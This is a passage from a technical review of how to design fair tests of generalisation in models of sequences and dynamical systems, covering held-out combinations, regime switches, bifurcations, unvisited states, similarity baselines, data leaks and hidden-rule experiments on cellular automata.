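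Rule extrapolation is harder to justify as a test than a grid of parameters. Every rate and every frequency in the grid occurs in training, whereas the training strings for rule extrapolation never break a rule and so don't determine how a model should continue after a broken one. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a standard based on simplicity, in which an ideal model gives more weight to shorter explanations of the training data. By that standard, keeping the numbers equal is reasonable if "equal numbers" is a simple rule in its own right. A model that treats a rule-breaking prompt as noise isn't demonstrably wrong.

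In a version for dynamics, every training collision could conserve both momentum and kinetic energy. The test context would contain a collision that conserves only momentum. For example, two balls of equal mass that approach at 3 and −1 might leave at 0 and 2, which keeps the total momentum at 2 but loses energy. The designer would then check whether the model's prediction for the next collision conserves momentum.

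### Scale, coverage and built-in structure

Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because the 60-template training set also had ten times as many videos as the smallest set. Training on six templates with a million videos each would have separated the two explanations.

Uselis and colleagues did separate them, using images. They trained a network on three of the nine combinations of two attributes, then quadrupled the number of images. Accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent on unseen combinations. Adding combinations helped much more, but accuracy passed 90 per cent on most datasets only when training covered at least three-quarters of the combinations. In the grid of decay rates and frequencies, that would mean *k* = 5.

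They also prove that two partners per value can be enough if a network represents each combination as the sum of one component for each attribute. The networks they trained came close to this structure only after seeing most of the combinations, so it could help with only the few that remained.

Redhardt and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary networks. They trained plain feedforward networks on tasks that each involved imitating a small network whose weights were a weighted sum of a few modules. The trained networks learned to handle new combinations of modules as their size and the number of training tasks grew. With 16 modules combined three at a time, their outputs accounted for 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs, even when the networks had to identify the task from examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible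 tasks. Redhardt and colleagues see this as a challenge to the view that networks need built-in structure to combine familiar parts.

Larger models don't always help, though. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used tasks in which one random table combines two symbols and a second random table combines the result with a third symbol. A model can learn that two pairs of symbols are interchangeable only from examples in which they lead to the same answer in the same contexts. Success on a new combination depended on how many such contexts the training data contained. The amount of data needed for perfect accuracy grew as a power of the number of symbols, and making the model about 20 times larger left the exponent essentially unchanged.

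How the parts combine probably explains much of this difference. In Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, a module makes the same kind of contribution to every sum, so a model can learn a lot about it from a few combinations. Knowing one entry in a random table doesn't help predict the others. The recurrence family is more like the sums than the random table, because one coefficient is a simple product and the other depends only on the decay rate.

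Performance on new combinations also depends on what the model has to predict. Pruthi and colleagues trained transformers on series of random substitution tables, where no two series had the same effect. Models trained only on final answers got none of the new series right, while those trained to write out every intermediate result were nearly perfect when the new series were as long as the familiar ones. A model trained to predict the hundredth state of a system directly, instead of every state in turn, skips the intermediate results and may fail on new combinations for that reason alone.

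The main argument for built-in structure is that models with it need to see fewer combinations in training. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary image encoder with one that divides the image into objects. Each encoder fed a small or a large transformer, which answered questions about objects with new combinations of shape, size and material. All the training sets had 40,000 images. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark where dividing the image helped most.

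| Variety in training | Ordinary, small transformer | Objects, small transformer | Ordinary, large transformer | Objects, large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Low | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Dividing the image into objects raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points with the small transformer. It made little difference with the large one, and slightly lowered accuracy when training was varied. On the other two benchmarks, the advantage was never more than 1.6 points. The object-based encoder also had extra training on the benchmark's own images, which may account for some of its lead.

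Kapl and colleagues also gave a transformer the true properties of every object, so it did not have to extract them from the image. It was nearly perfect on familiar combinations but got noticeably worse on new ones as training became less varied. Evidently, giving a model the separate parts doesn't guarantee that it will recombine them. Less variety also made the familiar combinations easier, so choosing training sets by those scores alone would have favoured the ones that led to the worst generalisation.

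Camposampiero and colleagues found a larger benefit from structure. Their design improved accuracy on new combinations by 23.43 per cent over ordinary networks, while adding 16 per cent more parameters. Keeping attributes separate by giving each its own network adds about 600 per cent.

These results are consistent with Redhardt and colleagues, who accept that the choice of network affects how much data it needs. A designer can use the dial to measure this difference for dynamics by training an ordinary transformer and a network with separate components for decay and frequency at every *k*, then comparing the lowest setting at which each one passes. If the structured network passes at *k* = 2 and the transformer only at *k* = 5, the transformer needs 18 more training systems.

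## Changing the regime between training and test

In the tests described so far, each sequence follows one rule from beginning to end, and most of the test systems behave in the same general way as the training systems. Regime-shift tests drop these conditions, but researchers use the term for several different changes. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environmental shifts, which come from physical parameters or boundary conditions, from temporal shifts, which arise as a system evolves over a long time. Dividing the changes into four kinds is more useful for designing a test, because a model needs to know something different in each case.

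| Change | What is new in the test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The rule changes partway through a sequence | Usually the family of rules |
| Bifurcation | A parameter passes a point where behaviour changes in kind | The form of the rule |
| Unvisited states | The system starts somewhere that no training sequence went | The rule and its parameters |
| Longer horizon | The sequence continues past the training length | The rule, its parameters and the starting states |

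### A rule that changes partway through

The recurrence *x*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *b*·*x*(*t*−1) with *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5 produces 2, 2, 1, 0, −0.5. Suppose the generator then changes the rule to *a* = 0 and *b* = −1, an oscillation that turns 90° per step and never decays. Each new value is now the negative of the value two steps earlier, so the sequence continues 0, 0.5, 0.

| New value | Correct | Prediction from the old rule | Possible values, given the context and the switch |
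|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5*a*, so anything from −1 to 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5*b*, so anything from 0 to 0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first new value is unpredictable because nothing earlier in the sequence signals the change. It fixes *a* at 0, but the second new value depends only on *b*, which is still unknown. If the generator changes the rule at most once per sequence, these two values determine the new rule, and a model can work out that the next value is 0. Scoring should therefore start with the third new value. A wrong prediction there can also show how the model failed, since a model that keeps to the old rule will predict 0.5, and one that fits a single rule to the whole sequence by least squares will predict about 0.44.

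With noise, a surprising value might come from a new rule or from a bad measurement, so even an ideal predictor has to weigh the possibilities. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, built a reference solver that does this. For each step *k* at which the rule could have changed, the solver fits a new rule to the data after *k* and makes a prediction *m*ₖ. It then averages the predictions:

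prediction = Σ *α*ₖ·*m*ₖ

where *α*ₖ is the probability, given the data so far, that the change came at step *k*.

In one experiment, transformers were trained on 40-step sequences from linear systems whose rule changed once, between steps 15 and 25, and tested on 5,000 new sequences with the change at step 17. Every model's error jumped at the change and then fell. A transformer given no information about the timing closely tracked a solver that averages over the possible change times, and one given the timing in advance matched a solver with the same information. The jump was therefore mostly unavoidable. In a related regression task, uncertainty about the timing also raised errors before the change, which Dudley and colleagues attribute to hedging.

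These transformers had trained on sequences where the rule changed in the same range of steps, so the test shows that they can adapt to new rules but not that they can handle a kind of event they never saw in training. Tang and colleagues tested for this second ability by training two networks only on sequences with a constant rule, then switching the rule halfway through 50-step test sequences. Both networks adapted, but the selective state-space model (the design behind Mamba) recovered sooner than GPT-2 and reached a lower error. The Kalman filter did much worse than either, but it kept using the old system's parameters, so it was a weak baseline. A solver like Dudley and colleagues' would have been a more useful comparison.

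The state-space model may have recovered sooner because it forgets earlier observations faster. Tang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the effect of one disturbed observation on the model's later errors shrinks exponentially. The corresponding bound for transformers shrinks only in proportion to one over the elapsed time. These are upper bounds, though, and the switching experiment doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting.

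Old data can sometimes be worth using after a switch rather than forgetting. In one of Dudley and colleagues' regression tasks, the new rule was roughly the old one with its signs reversed. A transformer that had information about when the switch would happen matched a solver that used this relationship.

Old data also matter if an earlier rule can return. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* used sequences that jump between several five-dimensional rotations, with a label at the start of each segment to identify the system. An ideal predictor makes errors only on the first six entries from each new system. Early in training, the transformer predicted the third system in a sequence much less accurately than the first at the same number of steps into the segment. It began to overcome this interference after about 2 million training examples. Even at the best point in training,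 its predictions six to eight steps into a new system were worse the more systems had come before it, which a test with only one switch would not have shown.

When a segment returned to an earlier system, the researchers sometimes replaced its label with another system's. The transformer's first prediction was then wrong, but its later predictions hardly changed, because it was identifying the system from the observations rather than the label. Tests that return to earlier systems should therefore report the first prediction after each switch separately from the rest.

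### Past a bifurcation

A bifurcation is a change in the kind of behaviour a system shows as one of its parameters passes a certain value. A standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of a population with limited resources:

*x*(*t*+1) = *c*·*x*(*t*)·(1 − *x*(*t*))

The values settle at 0.643 when *c* = 2.8, but end up alternating between 0.513 and 0.799 when *c* = 3.2. The bifurcation between these two behaviours is at *c* = 3. Near the resting value, each step multiplies a small displacement by 2 − *c*. This factor is −0.8 when *c* = 2.8, so displacements die out, and −1.2 when *c* = 3.2, so they grow.

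The equation is the same on both sides of the bifurcation, which can make the test easier than it looks. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) reports on a transformer with only 8,304 parameters that learned the logistic map from sequences with *c* between 2 and 3, all of which converge to a single value. The model received *c* as an input. In rollouts with higher values of *c*, it produced cycles of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 values, and then chaos as *c* increased further.

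The starting values in training covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and for any given *x* the next value is proportional to *c*. The model could therefore get everything right by extending a straight line in *c* from the range 2–3 to the range 3–4, though a network is not guaranteed to do this. When the researchers broke the link between parameters and trajectories in a control, the cycles disappeared, so the model evidently relied on what it had learned about *c*.

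The true map's cycles double in length at *c* = 3, 3.449, 3.544 and so on. The first gap is about 4.75 times the second, and the ratio of successive gaps approaches 4.6692, the Feigenbaum constant. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, the transformer's ratio was 4.6687, the paper's most precise figure. But a model that had learned the wrong map could also get close to the constant, because a large class of one-humped maps shares this limit. The values of *c* at which the doublings occur are better evidence, because they differ from map to map. The paper measures these values and the ratio separately. It also cites experiments from 2026 in which transformers failed to predict collapses absent from their training, while reservoir computers succeeded.

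A reservoir computer is a large recurrent network with random, fixed connections, in which training adjusts only the final layer, called the readout. *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) trained readouts at two values of a parameter *ρ*, −0.01 and −0.007. The system has a stable resting state at −√(−*ρ*) and an unstable one at +√(−*ρ*), which meet and vanish in a bifurcation at *ρ* = 0. The method extrapolated the change between the two readouts and so followed both states towards the bifurcation, even though the training sequences had approached only the stable one. The two training values are 0.003 apart, and the bifurcation is a further 0.007 away.

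A model that doesn't receive the parameter has to discover how the systems differ. Trede, Doll and colleagues studied such models in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. They use "topological out-of-domain generalisation" to mean correct prediction in a regime that is not topologically equivalent to any regime in training. Two systems are topologically equivalent if a continuous, reversible distortion turns the paths of one into the paths of the other without reversing their direction. No such distortion can turn paths that settle at a point into an endless oscillation.

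The experiments used the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, and the Selkov system, a model of a chemical process in cells.

| | Lorenz | Selkov |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values in training | 16, from 5 to 22.5 | 15, from 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Behaviour in training | Settles at one of two points | Settles at a point |
| Parameter values in the test | 30, from 22.5 to 35 | 15, from 0.3 to 0.8 |
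| New behaviour | Chaos, from about 24 | Steady oscillation |
| Duration of training sequences | 50 time units | 5 time units |
| Duration of test sequences | 200 time units | 500 time units |

The standard model learns one number *l* for each training system and uses it to adjust a common set of weights:

weights = *θ*₀ + *l*·*θ*₁

Here *θ*₀ and *θ*₁ are the same for all systems. Trede and colleagues identify three reasons why such a model fails outside its training range. One is that *l* has to control both where the system rests and how it moves around that point, although these may change in different ways. In the Lorenz system, the equations depend linearly on the parameter *ρ*, while the resting points, at *x* = ±√(8(*ρ* − 1)/3), grow with its square root. Their remedy, feature splitting, gives each system two numbers, one for the weights that affect local motion and one for those that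 only shift the system's position.

Another reason is that *l* can affect every weight, whereas *ρ* appears in only one place in the Lorenz equations. Small spurious effects may do no harm within the training range, but they grow in proportion to the distance from it. To suppress them, the researchers penalise dependence on *l* and limit how many independent ways the weights can vary.

The third reason applies only to models that predict in fixed time steps. Even if a system's equations depend linearly on the parameter, the change over a whole step does not, so weights that vary linearly with *l* can't match it exactly. The researchers derive a formula for how far outside the training range such a model remains reliable, but they don't remove the mismatch.

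On the Selkov system, feature splitting helped most. Models with it predicted both the start of the oscillation and the return to rest at lower parameter values. Giving the standard model two numbers without assigning them separate roles did not have the same effect, and adding the penalty did not consistently improve the results further. On the Lorenz system, feature splitting alone was not enough, and combining it with the penalty produced the lowest errors. At *ρ* = 29, a model with the penalty correctly behaved chaotically, while one without it settled at a point. The error comparisons use the median of ten runs, but the published diagrams for the Selkov system show each method's best run.

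A calculation from the equations shows that the Selkov system oscillates when its parameter is between two bifurcations, at about 0.42 and 0.79. The lowest training value was 0.8, so the upper one is just below the training range. Predicting the return to rest at 0.42 is therefore much stronger evidence of generalisation than predicting the start of oscillation at 0.79.

To choose *l* for a test system, the researchers fitted a simple curve, such as a power law or a parabola, relating the learned values of *l* to the true parameter values of the training systems. They then extended the curve to the test system's parameter value. This method requires knowing the true parameter values, and a failure could come from the curve as well as from the network.

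The part of each sequence used for training also matters. Trede and colleagues kept the Selkov training sequences short so that they mainly showed the system approaching its resting point. Once a noise-free system has settled, its value stays constant, so later data can't show whether a small displacement would die out quickly, slowly or in a spiral. Discarding the early part of each sequence may therefore remove the only evidence of an approaching bifurcation.

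Scores also need to be reported separately for each regime, because an average over all the test values could hide a failure at the point where the behaviour changes in kind. *Bifurcations from Weight Space* (2026) reports results beyond the training range separately for oscillations, resting points and chaos. In some of its tests, an oscillation only grows or shrinks as the parameter leaves the training range, which is not a bifurcation.

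### States that training never reached

A test can also show a model unfamiliar behaviour without changing the system's rule or parameters. For example, a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys always comes to rest at the bottom of one valley or the other. Each resting place is an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin. If all the training sequences end in the left valley, a test can start the ball in a state that leads to the right one.

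Whether this test is fair depends on what a model could have learned from the training data. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. They call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the class under consideration that has zero error on the training region also has zero error on the test region.

They prove that systems with several attractors generally fail this condition if the class contains all smooth rules and the data come from only some of the basins. A one-variable example shows why. Suppose *x* changes at the rate

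*x* − *x*³

Under the rule d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³, any negative start leads to −1 and any positive start leads to 1. A second rule is the same for negative *x* but uses *x* − *x*³/4 for positive *x*. The two pieces join smoothly at 0, and paths from negative starts are unchanged, but positive starts now lead to 2. Replacing the 4 with other positive numbers can put this attractor anywhere to the right of 0. No amount of data from negative starts can distinguish these rules, because those paths never reach positive *x*.

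If the form of the rule is known, data from one region can determine the behaviour in another. For example, if the rate must be *αx* + *βx*³, a single path from −0.5 towards −1 determines that *α* = 1 and *β* = −1, and so also determines the behaviour for positive *x*. Göring and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that choose terms from a fixed list, provided that the list includes the right ones. Paths that are too simple are an exception. For example, a system that stays at −1 from the start shows only that *α* + *β* = 0.

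They also trained three common kinds of model on the Duffing system, which behaves like the ball in the two valleys. Each kind was trained independently 50 times on paths from one basin. The models reproduced those paths but failed to generalise properly to the other basin, and more data from the same basin did not help. The same designs could learn both basins when the training data covered both, so they could represent the correct rule.

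Further training can even undo a correct solution. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that modelled both basins correctly and trained them further on data from only one. The error on the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error on the training basin stayed much the same. They found that the correct solutions were not stable under training, so the networks could drift away from them without raising the error on the remaining data.

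Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, got a different result on the Duffing system. They trained a reservoir computer on ten paths from one basin, then gave it the first ten observations of each test path. It correctly predicted that the other attractor existed, where it was, and that it was a fixed point.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Strict learnability requires every model that fits the training region perfectly to generalise, whereas Norton and colleagues needed only one method whose inductive bias happened to favour the right rule. Göring and colleagues allow for this with a second, looser measure, the distribution of test errors among all the models that fit perfectly. A problem can fail the strict definition even if most of those models generalise well.

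The Duffing system is also a fairly easy test. Its two valleys are mirror images, so a learner biased towards symmetrical rules would get the second valley right, but that bias wouldn't help with valleys of different shapes. Norton and colleagues included random terms in their network that break this symmetry, so such a bias may not explain their success. The basins also wind around each other. A fast ball can swing through the right valley before it settles in the left one, so data from a single basin can include positions on both sides. A harder test could give the valleys different depths and keep all the training paths well away from the second one.

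The recurrence family has no second basin, because all its decaying oscillations end at 0. A designer can still test unvisited states by using larger values. For example, a model trained only on values between −5 and 5 could receive 20, 20, 10, 0, for which the correct next value is −5. The test is reasonable if the model can be expected to treat the rule as linear, because a linear rule still holds when every value is multiplied by ten. If the family also included rules that were linear only for small values, the training data would not determine the answer.

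### Longer sequences

The mildest change is to test on longer sequences from the same kind of system. Tang and colleagues trained GPT-2 and a state-space model on 30-step sequences from 10,000 random linear systems, then tested them on 50-step sequences from another 10,000 systems of the same kind. The two networks performed similarly up to step 30. After that, GPT-2's error clearly rose, while the state-space model's stayed comparatively stable.

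The networks predicted one step at a time and received the true values as they went along, so they had more evidence about the system at step 40 than at step 30. Missing information therefore can't explain the rise, which more likely comes from how a network handles length. The standard version of GPT-2 learns a separate code for each position in a sequence, so training on 30 steps leaves the code for position 40 untrained. A state-space model applies the same update at every step and needs no such codes.

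An easy way to check whether unfamiliar positions cause the transformer's rising error is to give it only the latest 30 values at each step, numbered from 1 to 30. If the error stops rising, the transformer can still infer the rule and was failing only because of the positions. The original test would then provide little evidence about whether it had learned the dynamics. Tang and colleagues discuss this kind of sliding window but object that it needs more computation and that existing guarantees for transformers don't automatically cover it. Both objections are sensible for a control system but don't matter for a diagnostic test.

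A longer run can also take a system into new states. An oscillation that keeps 97 per cent of its amplitude at each step has 40 per cent of it left after 30 steps and 22 per cent after 50. A slowly growing oscillation would reach values larger than any in training. To separate the effect of new states from that of length, the designer can cut out steps 31 to 50 of each test sequence and give them to the model as a separate short sequence. If the model predicts these steps well once it has enough values to identify the rule, the new states do not explain its errors on the full sequence.

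Long rollouts are even more demanding. Trede and colleagues trained their Selkov models on sequences of up to 20 steps and then had them produce runs of 5,000 steps. Tang and colleagues tested only one-step predictions, so their experiment doesn't show whether the state-space model would remain stable over such long runs.

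## Ruling out shortcuts with baselines and controls

A shortcut is a way of predicting that fits the training cases without following the rule, and it can be much subtler than memorising them. If a shortcut also works on a held-out case, a model can get that case right by using it.

Suppose a test uses oscillators that never decay, at frequencies held out of training. An oscillator that turns 45° at each step repeats its values every eight steps, so a program that finds a similar stretch earlier in the context and copies what came next will be right indefinitely.

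Tests on new combinations can have a similar weakness. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models, which predict from the similarity between a new input and each training input. They prove that if similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share, the model's answer for a new pair of parts is always the sum of one number for each part. Such a model can't infer A = C from A = B and B = C. But in a grid of force laws and kinds of friction, the two forces on an object add, so its acceleration at a given position and velocity is a sum of this kind. A kernel model could therefore do well on the withheld combinations, although Lippl and Stachenfeld show that memorised training pairs can distort its answers.

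### Similarity baselines

The simplest check is to run a nearest-neighbour predictor, like the one in Marcus's toy example, on the same split. Another baseline is a kernel predictor, which uses all the training cases but gives more weight to similar ones. If either scores as well as the model on the held-out cases, the test provides no evidence that the model does anything more sophisticated.

When each sequence has its own rule, the baseline should search the context instead of the training set. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) describe such a baseline in *Context parroting*. It finds the earlier stretch of context that most closely matches the last few values, then copies what followed. They compared it with six pretrained forecasting models on 135 chaotic systems, with 20 starting points per system. Given 512 values of context, copying had a lower forecasting error than all six models and came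 closer to the systems' long-term statistics.

Zhang and Gilpin say that a model that can't beat the copying baseline has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. Beating it is weaker evidence that a model has learned the physics, because the model may be using another shortcut. Chronos beat copying when the context was short, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that one reason is its ability to continue a local trend.

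The baseline also needs the same context length as the model, because copying improves as the context grows. The one-step prediction error from copying shrinks roughly as *L*^(−1/*d*), where *L* is the context length and *d* is the dimension of the set of states that the system visits. If *d* is 2, quadrupling the context halves the error.

Plain copying works less well when a sequence decays. The sequence 2, 2, 1, 0, −0.5 shrinks to one-sixteenth of its size over a full oscillation, so copying the previous cycle gives values 16 times too large. A program that rescales the copied stretch to match the latest values would predict correctly, so it is a useful second baseline for any linear system.

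### A solver that knows the form of the rule

A similarity baseline shows how well a predictor can do without the rule. The designer can also write a solver that is given the rule's general form and works out the details from the same data as the model, to see how well a predictor could do using the rule.

If the solver fails on a case, the model's failure on the same case is weak evidence about the model's ability. In Guo and Liu's unfiltered test, their hand-built network completed 80.3 per cent of the rollouts, so a score of 79 per cent would have been close to the best that could be expected of a trained model.

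The solver should use only assumptions that the model could reasonably be expected to have. A solver given the form *αx* + *βx*³ can find an attractor that the training data never reached, but its success doesn't make the test fair if nothing would lead the model to favour cubic equations.

### A control with no gap

The designer should also train the same model with nothing systematically held out, as Bahdanau and colleagues did at *k* = 35. If the model succeeds in this control but fails on the systematic split, the failure is probably due to the cases missing from training.

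Varying the size of the gap makes the comparison more informative. When Hu and colleagues withheld a block of 21 × 21 sums around 50 + 50, GPT-2 still got the sums near the edge right, and its errors were concentrated towards the middle. Every training sum differed from 50 + 50 by at least 11 in one of its two numbers. With an 11 × 11 block, where that distance is 6, GPT-2 answered every sum correctly. The errors also appeared when Hu and colleagues moved the block, and when they extended the numbers to 200 and 500 and enlarged the block in proportion.

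Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write out each addition digit by digit. The errors moved to two triangular regions inside the block. For example, the model failed on 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, but succeeded on 42 + 43, which requires only 4 + 4. They conclude that the model reproduces steps it has seen instead of applying a rule flexibly.

That conclusion is less secure than the one about the original model. The withheld block contained every sum that needs the step 4 + 4 + 1, so the model had never seen that step, although it had seen 4 + 4 in the units column. It could have worked out the answer only by adding the carry separately. If training includes intermediate steps, the designer should check that the training data contain every necessary step as well as every number.

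### Searching for leaks

A leak gives the model information about the test answers that the split was supposed to withhold. The most obvious kind is a test sequence that also appears in training, perhaps in altered form. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 forecasting models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6 per cent of these were absent from every model's training data. One dataset was part of another, divided by 1,000 and published under a different name. The paper also cites documented cases in which leaks improved test scores by more than 50 per cent.

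A generator avoids most of these problems but can create its own duplicates. For example, two sequences from a linear recurrence may differ only in scale, so the designer should rescale all sequences to the same magnitude before searching for near-duplicates.

Leaks can also be indirect. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on German share prices from the 2020 crash and then forecasts American prices for the same months. It can reproduce the crash without having learned how the American market behaves, because the same shock affected both markets. The equivalent mistake in a simulation is to drive the training and test systems with the same random inputs, perhaps by reusing a seed. The model may then do well on the test systems because it has memorised the inputs. Each sequence should have its own random inputs.

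A search for similar cases needs a standard for what counts as close. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) describes a useful one for images. The researchers measured how similar each ordinary held-out image was to its closest match in a reference set, then chose a threshold that 95 per cent of these images passed. In four datasets that were supposed to be very different from the reference set, 93.7 to 99.3 per cent of the images also passed.

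The designer can measure how far each sequence from the held-out systems is from its nearest training sequence, and do the same for new sequences from the training systems. If the distances are about the same, the held-out systems produce behaviour much like what the model saw in training.

### A rule entry that similarity gets wrong

Gray's experiment with a hidden rule entry is unusual because it uses a proof, rather than a baseline's score, to rule out similarity as a shortcut. The table lists the whole rule, called parity, which gives 1 when the number of 1s is odd.

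| Pattern | Next value | Digits that differ from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 (hidden) | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 |

Changing one digit always switches the number of 1s between odd and even. The three nearest neighbours of any hidden pattern therefore have the opposite answer. Using more neighbours doesn't help. The five nearest to 111 have three answers of 0 and two of 1, and all seven have four answers of 0 and three of 1.

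A weighted vote fails too. If patterns at distances 1, 2 and 3 have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the votes are

for 1: 3*w*₂

for 0: 3*w*₁ + *w*₃

If the weights never increase with distance, the right answer can never win. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, it loses 1.5 to 3.25. Gray proves similar results for Gaussian processes, kernel ridge regression, decision trees and random forests. These methods score 0 per cent on the hidden pattern, which is worse than guessing.

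A preference for simple formulas leads to the same mistake. If *L*, *C* and *R* are the left, centre and right cells, the formula

*L* + *C* + *R* − 2(*LC* + *LR* + *CR*)

gives the right answer for all seven visible patterns but −3 for 111, which is closer to 0 than to 1. The correct formula has an extra term, 4*LCR*, which is zero for every visible pattern. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) gives a general version of this substitution, in which simpler terms replace the product of all the digits when one pattern is unseen.

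Not every model tends to learn the formula of lowest degree, and this tendency can depend on how the data is encoded. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) found in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that transformers may not learn this formula when tokens can take more than two values and are encoded as plain integers.

### How later steps reveal the hidden entry

The model's only evidence about the hidden entry comes from its effects on later steps. The table shows how a small part of a row, surrounded by 0s, evolves under the correct rule and under a rule that wrongly turns 111 into 0.

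| Step | If 111 gives 1 (correct) | If 111 gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0011100 | 0011100 |
| 1 | 0101010 | 0100010 |
| 2 | 1101011 | 1110111 |

At step 1, the two versions differ only in the middle cell, where the model gets no feedback. At step 2, they differ in three cells, and the model gets feedback on all three because none comes from the pattern 111 in the correct sequence.

Gray used a constraint solver to check whether this indirect evidence is sufficient. The solver treats the value of each hidden cell at step 1 as an unknown, *h*, and each visible cell at step 2 as an equation, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In the example, the middle cell at step 2 gives 0 + *h* + 0 = 1, so *h* must be 1. With one step, there are no equations, so the solver can't determine any hidden values. With two steps, a row of 101 cells has on average about 12.5 unknowns and 31 equations, and the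 solver determined the hidden values in every sample.

This makes the test fair but limits what success shows. Suppose a predictor were just a table of eight adjustable entries. If the eighth entry were wrong, the predictions at step 2 would be wrong, and training could correct it. So a model can learn the hidden entry from its effects, without inferring it from the other seven.

The random forest that Gray trained on the same starting rows predicted each later row directly from the starting row, so it never used its own predictions as inputs. It got the visible patterns completely right and the hidden ones right only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the time. A similarity method that worked step by step and trained on the errors at later steps would have been a closer comparison.

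### What the transformers recovered

In Gray's experiments, 8 of 80 runs succeeded after 50 passes through the training data, with 10 runs for each of the eight patterns. After 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the six patterns that had failed at first. Gray also proves that a single transformer layer can implement any three-cell rule exactly, so capacity was not the obstacle.

There are only two possible answers for the hidden entry, so a model that settled on one arbitrarily would be right in about half its runs. After the shorter training, only 8 of 80 runs succeeded, so most models evidently leaned towards the wrong answer, as a similarity method would. The 47 successes in 60 runs are well above half, but they include all 40 runs on four of the patterns and only 7 of the 20 runs on 000 and 111.

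If 110 is hidden, a model that had learned to count the 1s would still get it right, because the visible patterns 101 and 011 also contain two 1s and have the same answer as 110. Counting doesn't help in this way with 111 or 000, because no other pattern contains three 1s or none.

Gray limits the claim to similarity in the data as given, and argues that designing a representation in which similarity works would require knowing the answer. But a designer could try counting without knowing the answer, and a transformer's attention layers can easily add up neighbouring cells. This doesn't prove that the models relied on counting, but it means the proof against similarity is most convincing for the two patterns with the fewest successes.

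Training on one step at a time could help settle this. If the models still recovered 110 without evidence from later steps, counting or something like it would be the likely explanation. Gray ran that control, but on a different automaton called Rule D, in which each cell depends on five cells instead of three. Gray hid eight of the 32 entries in its table.

| Training on Rule D | Accuracy on hidden entries | Successful runs |
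|---|---|---|
| Four steps, passing on probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Four steps, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| One step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Four steps, with a leak | 99.3% | 10 of 10 |

Always giving the most common answer for the hidden entries would score 62.5 per cent, so the models trained on one step had learned essentially nothing about those entries. On this rule, at least, success depended on the indirect evidence and on how it reached the model. When the model passed on a probability such as 0.7, training could adjust it gradually, and this worked much better than rounding it.

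For the last row of the table, Gray deliberately withheld feedback on the hidden patterns only at the first predicted step, so the model saw their outcomes directly at later steps. Its score of 99.3 per cent confirms that it could learn the entries from ordinary feedback. But that score is close to the 96.7 per cent in the main experiment, so a programming error that caused the same leak there would not have been noticeable from the score. Designers need to check directly which predictions count towards the training objective.

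The amount of visible evidence matters too. On Rule D, performance dropped sharply when the share of hidden entries rose from 44 to 50 per cent. Accuracy on the hidden parity entry stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible cells passed about 85 per cent. Gray argues that this is because errors caused by the hidden entry are hard to detect while the model is still making many others. Stopping training early could therefore produce a failure where longer training would have succeeded.

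### Inside the successful models

Gray examined two transformers that had recovered the parity entry perfectly. Disabling the first layer reduced accuracy on the hidden pattern to 20.5 per cent in one model and 13.1 per cent in the other, and disabling the second reduced it to zero. The predictions Gray read out were almost never right before the second layer and always right after it. This suggests the first layer gathers the neighbouring cells and the second computes their parity.

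Gray also fitted a formula to the models' outputs and found large coefficients for the products of cells, as parity requires. But a formula with all eight terms can fit any function of three binary digits exactly, so the fit shows only that the models gave the right answer for all eight patterns. The experiments on the layers are better evidence because they show where the computation happens.

Similarity methods also worked much better when Gray applied them to the values inside the network. In the successful runs, a random forest applied after the transformer layers identified the hidden pattern's outcome correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time. The layers had placed patterns with the same answer close together. A proof that similarity methods fail on the input therefore doesn't show that they fail at every stage of the network.

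### The operator benchmark

A second experiment tests whether a transformer can identify a combination of operations that never occurred together in training. Each problem uses two of seven operators, which act on the binary digits of numbers from 0 to 63. For example, XOR gives 1 where two digits differ, and OR gives 1 where at least one is 1.

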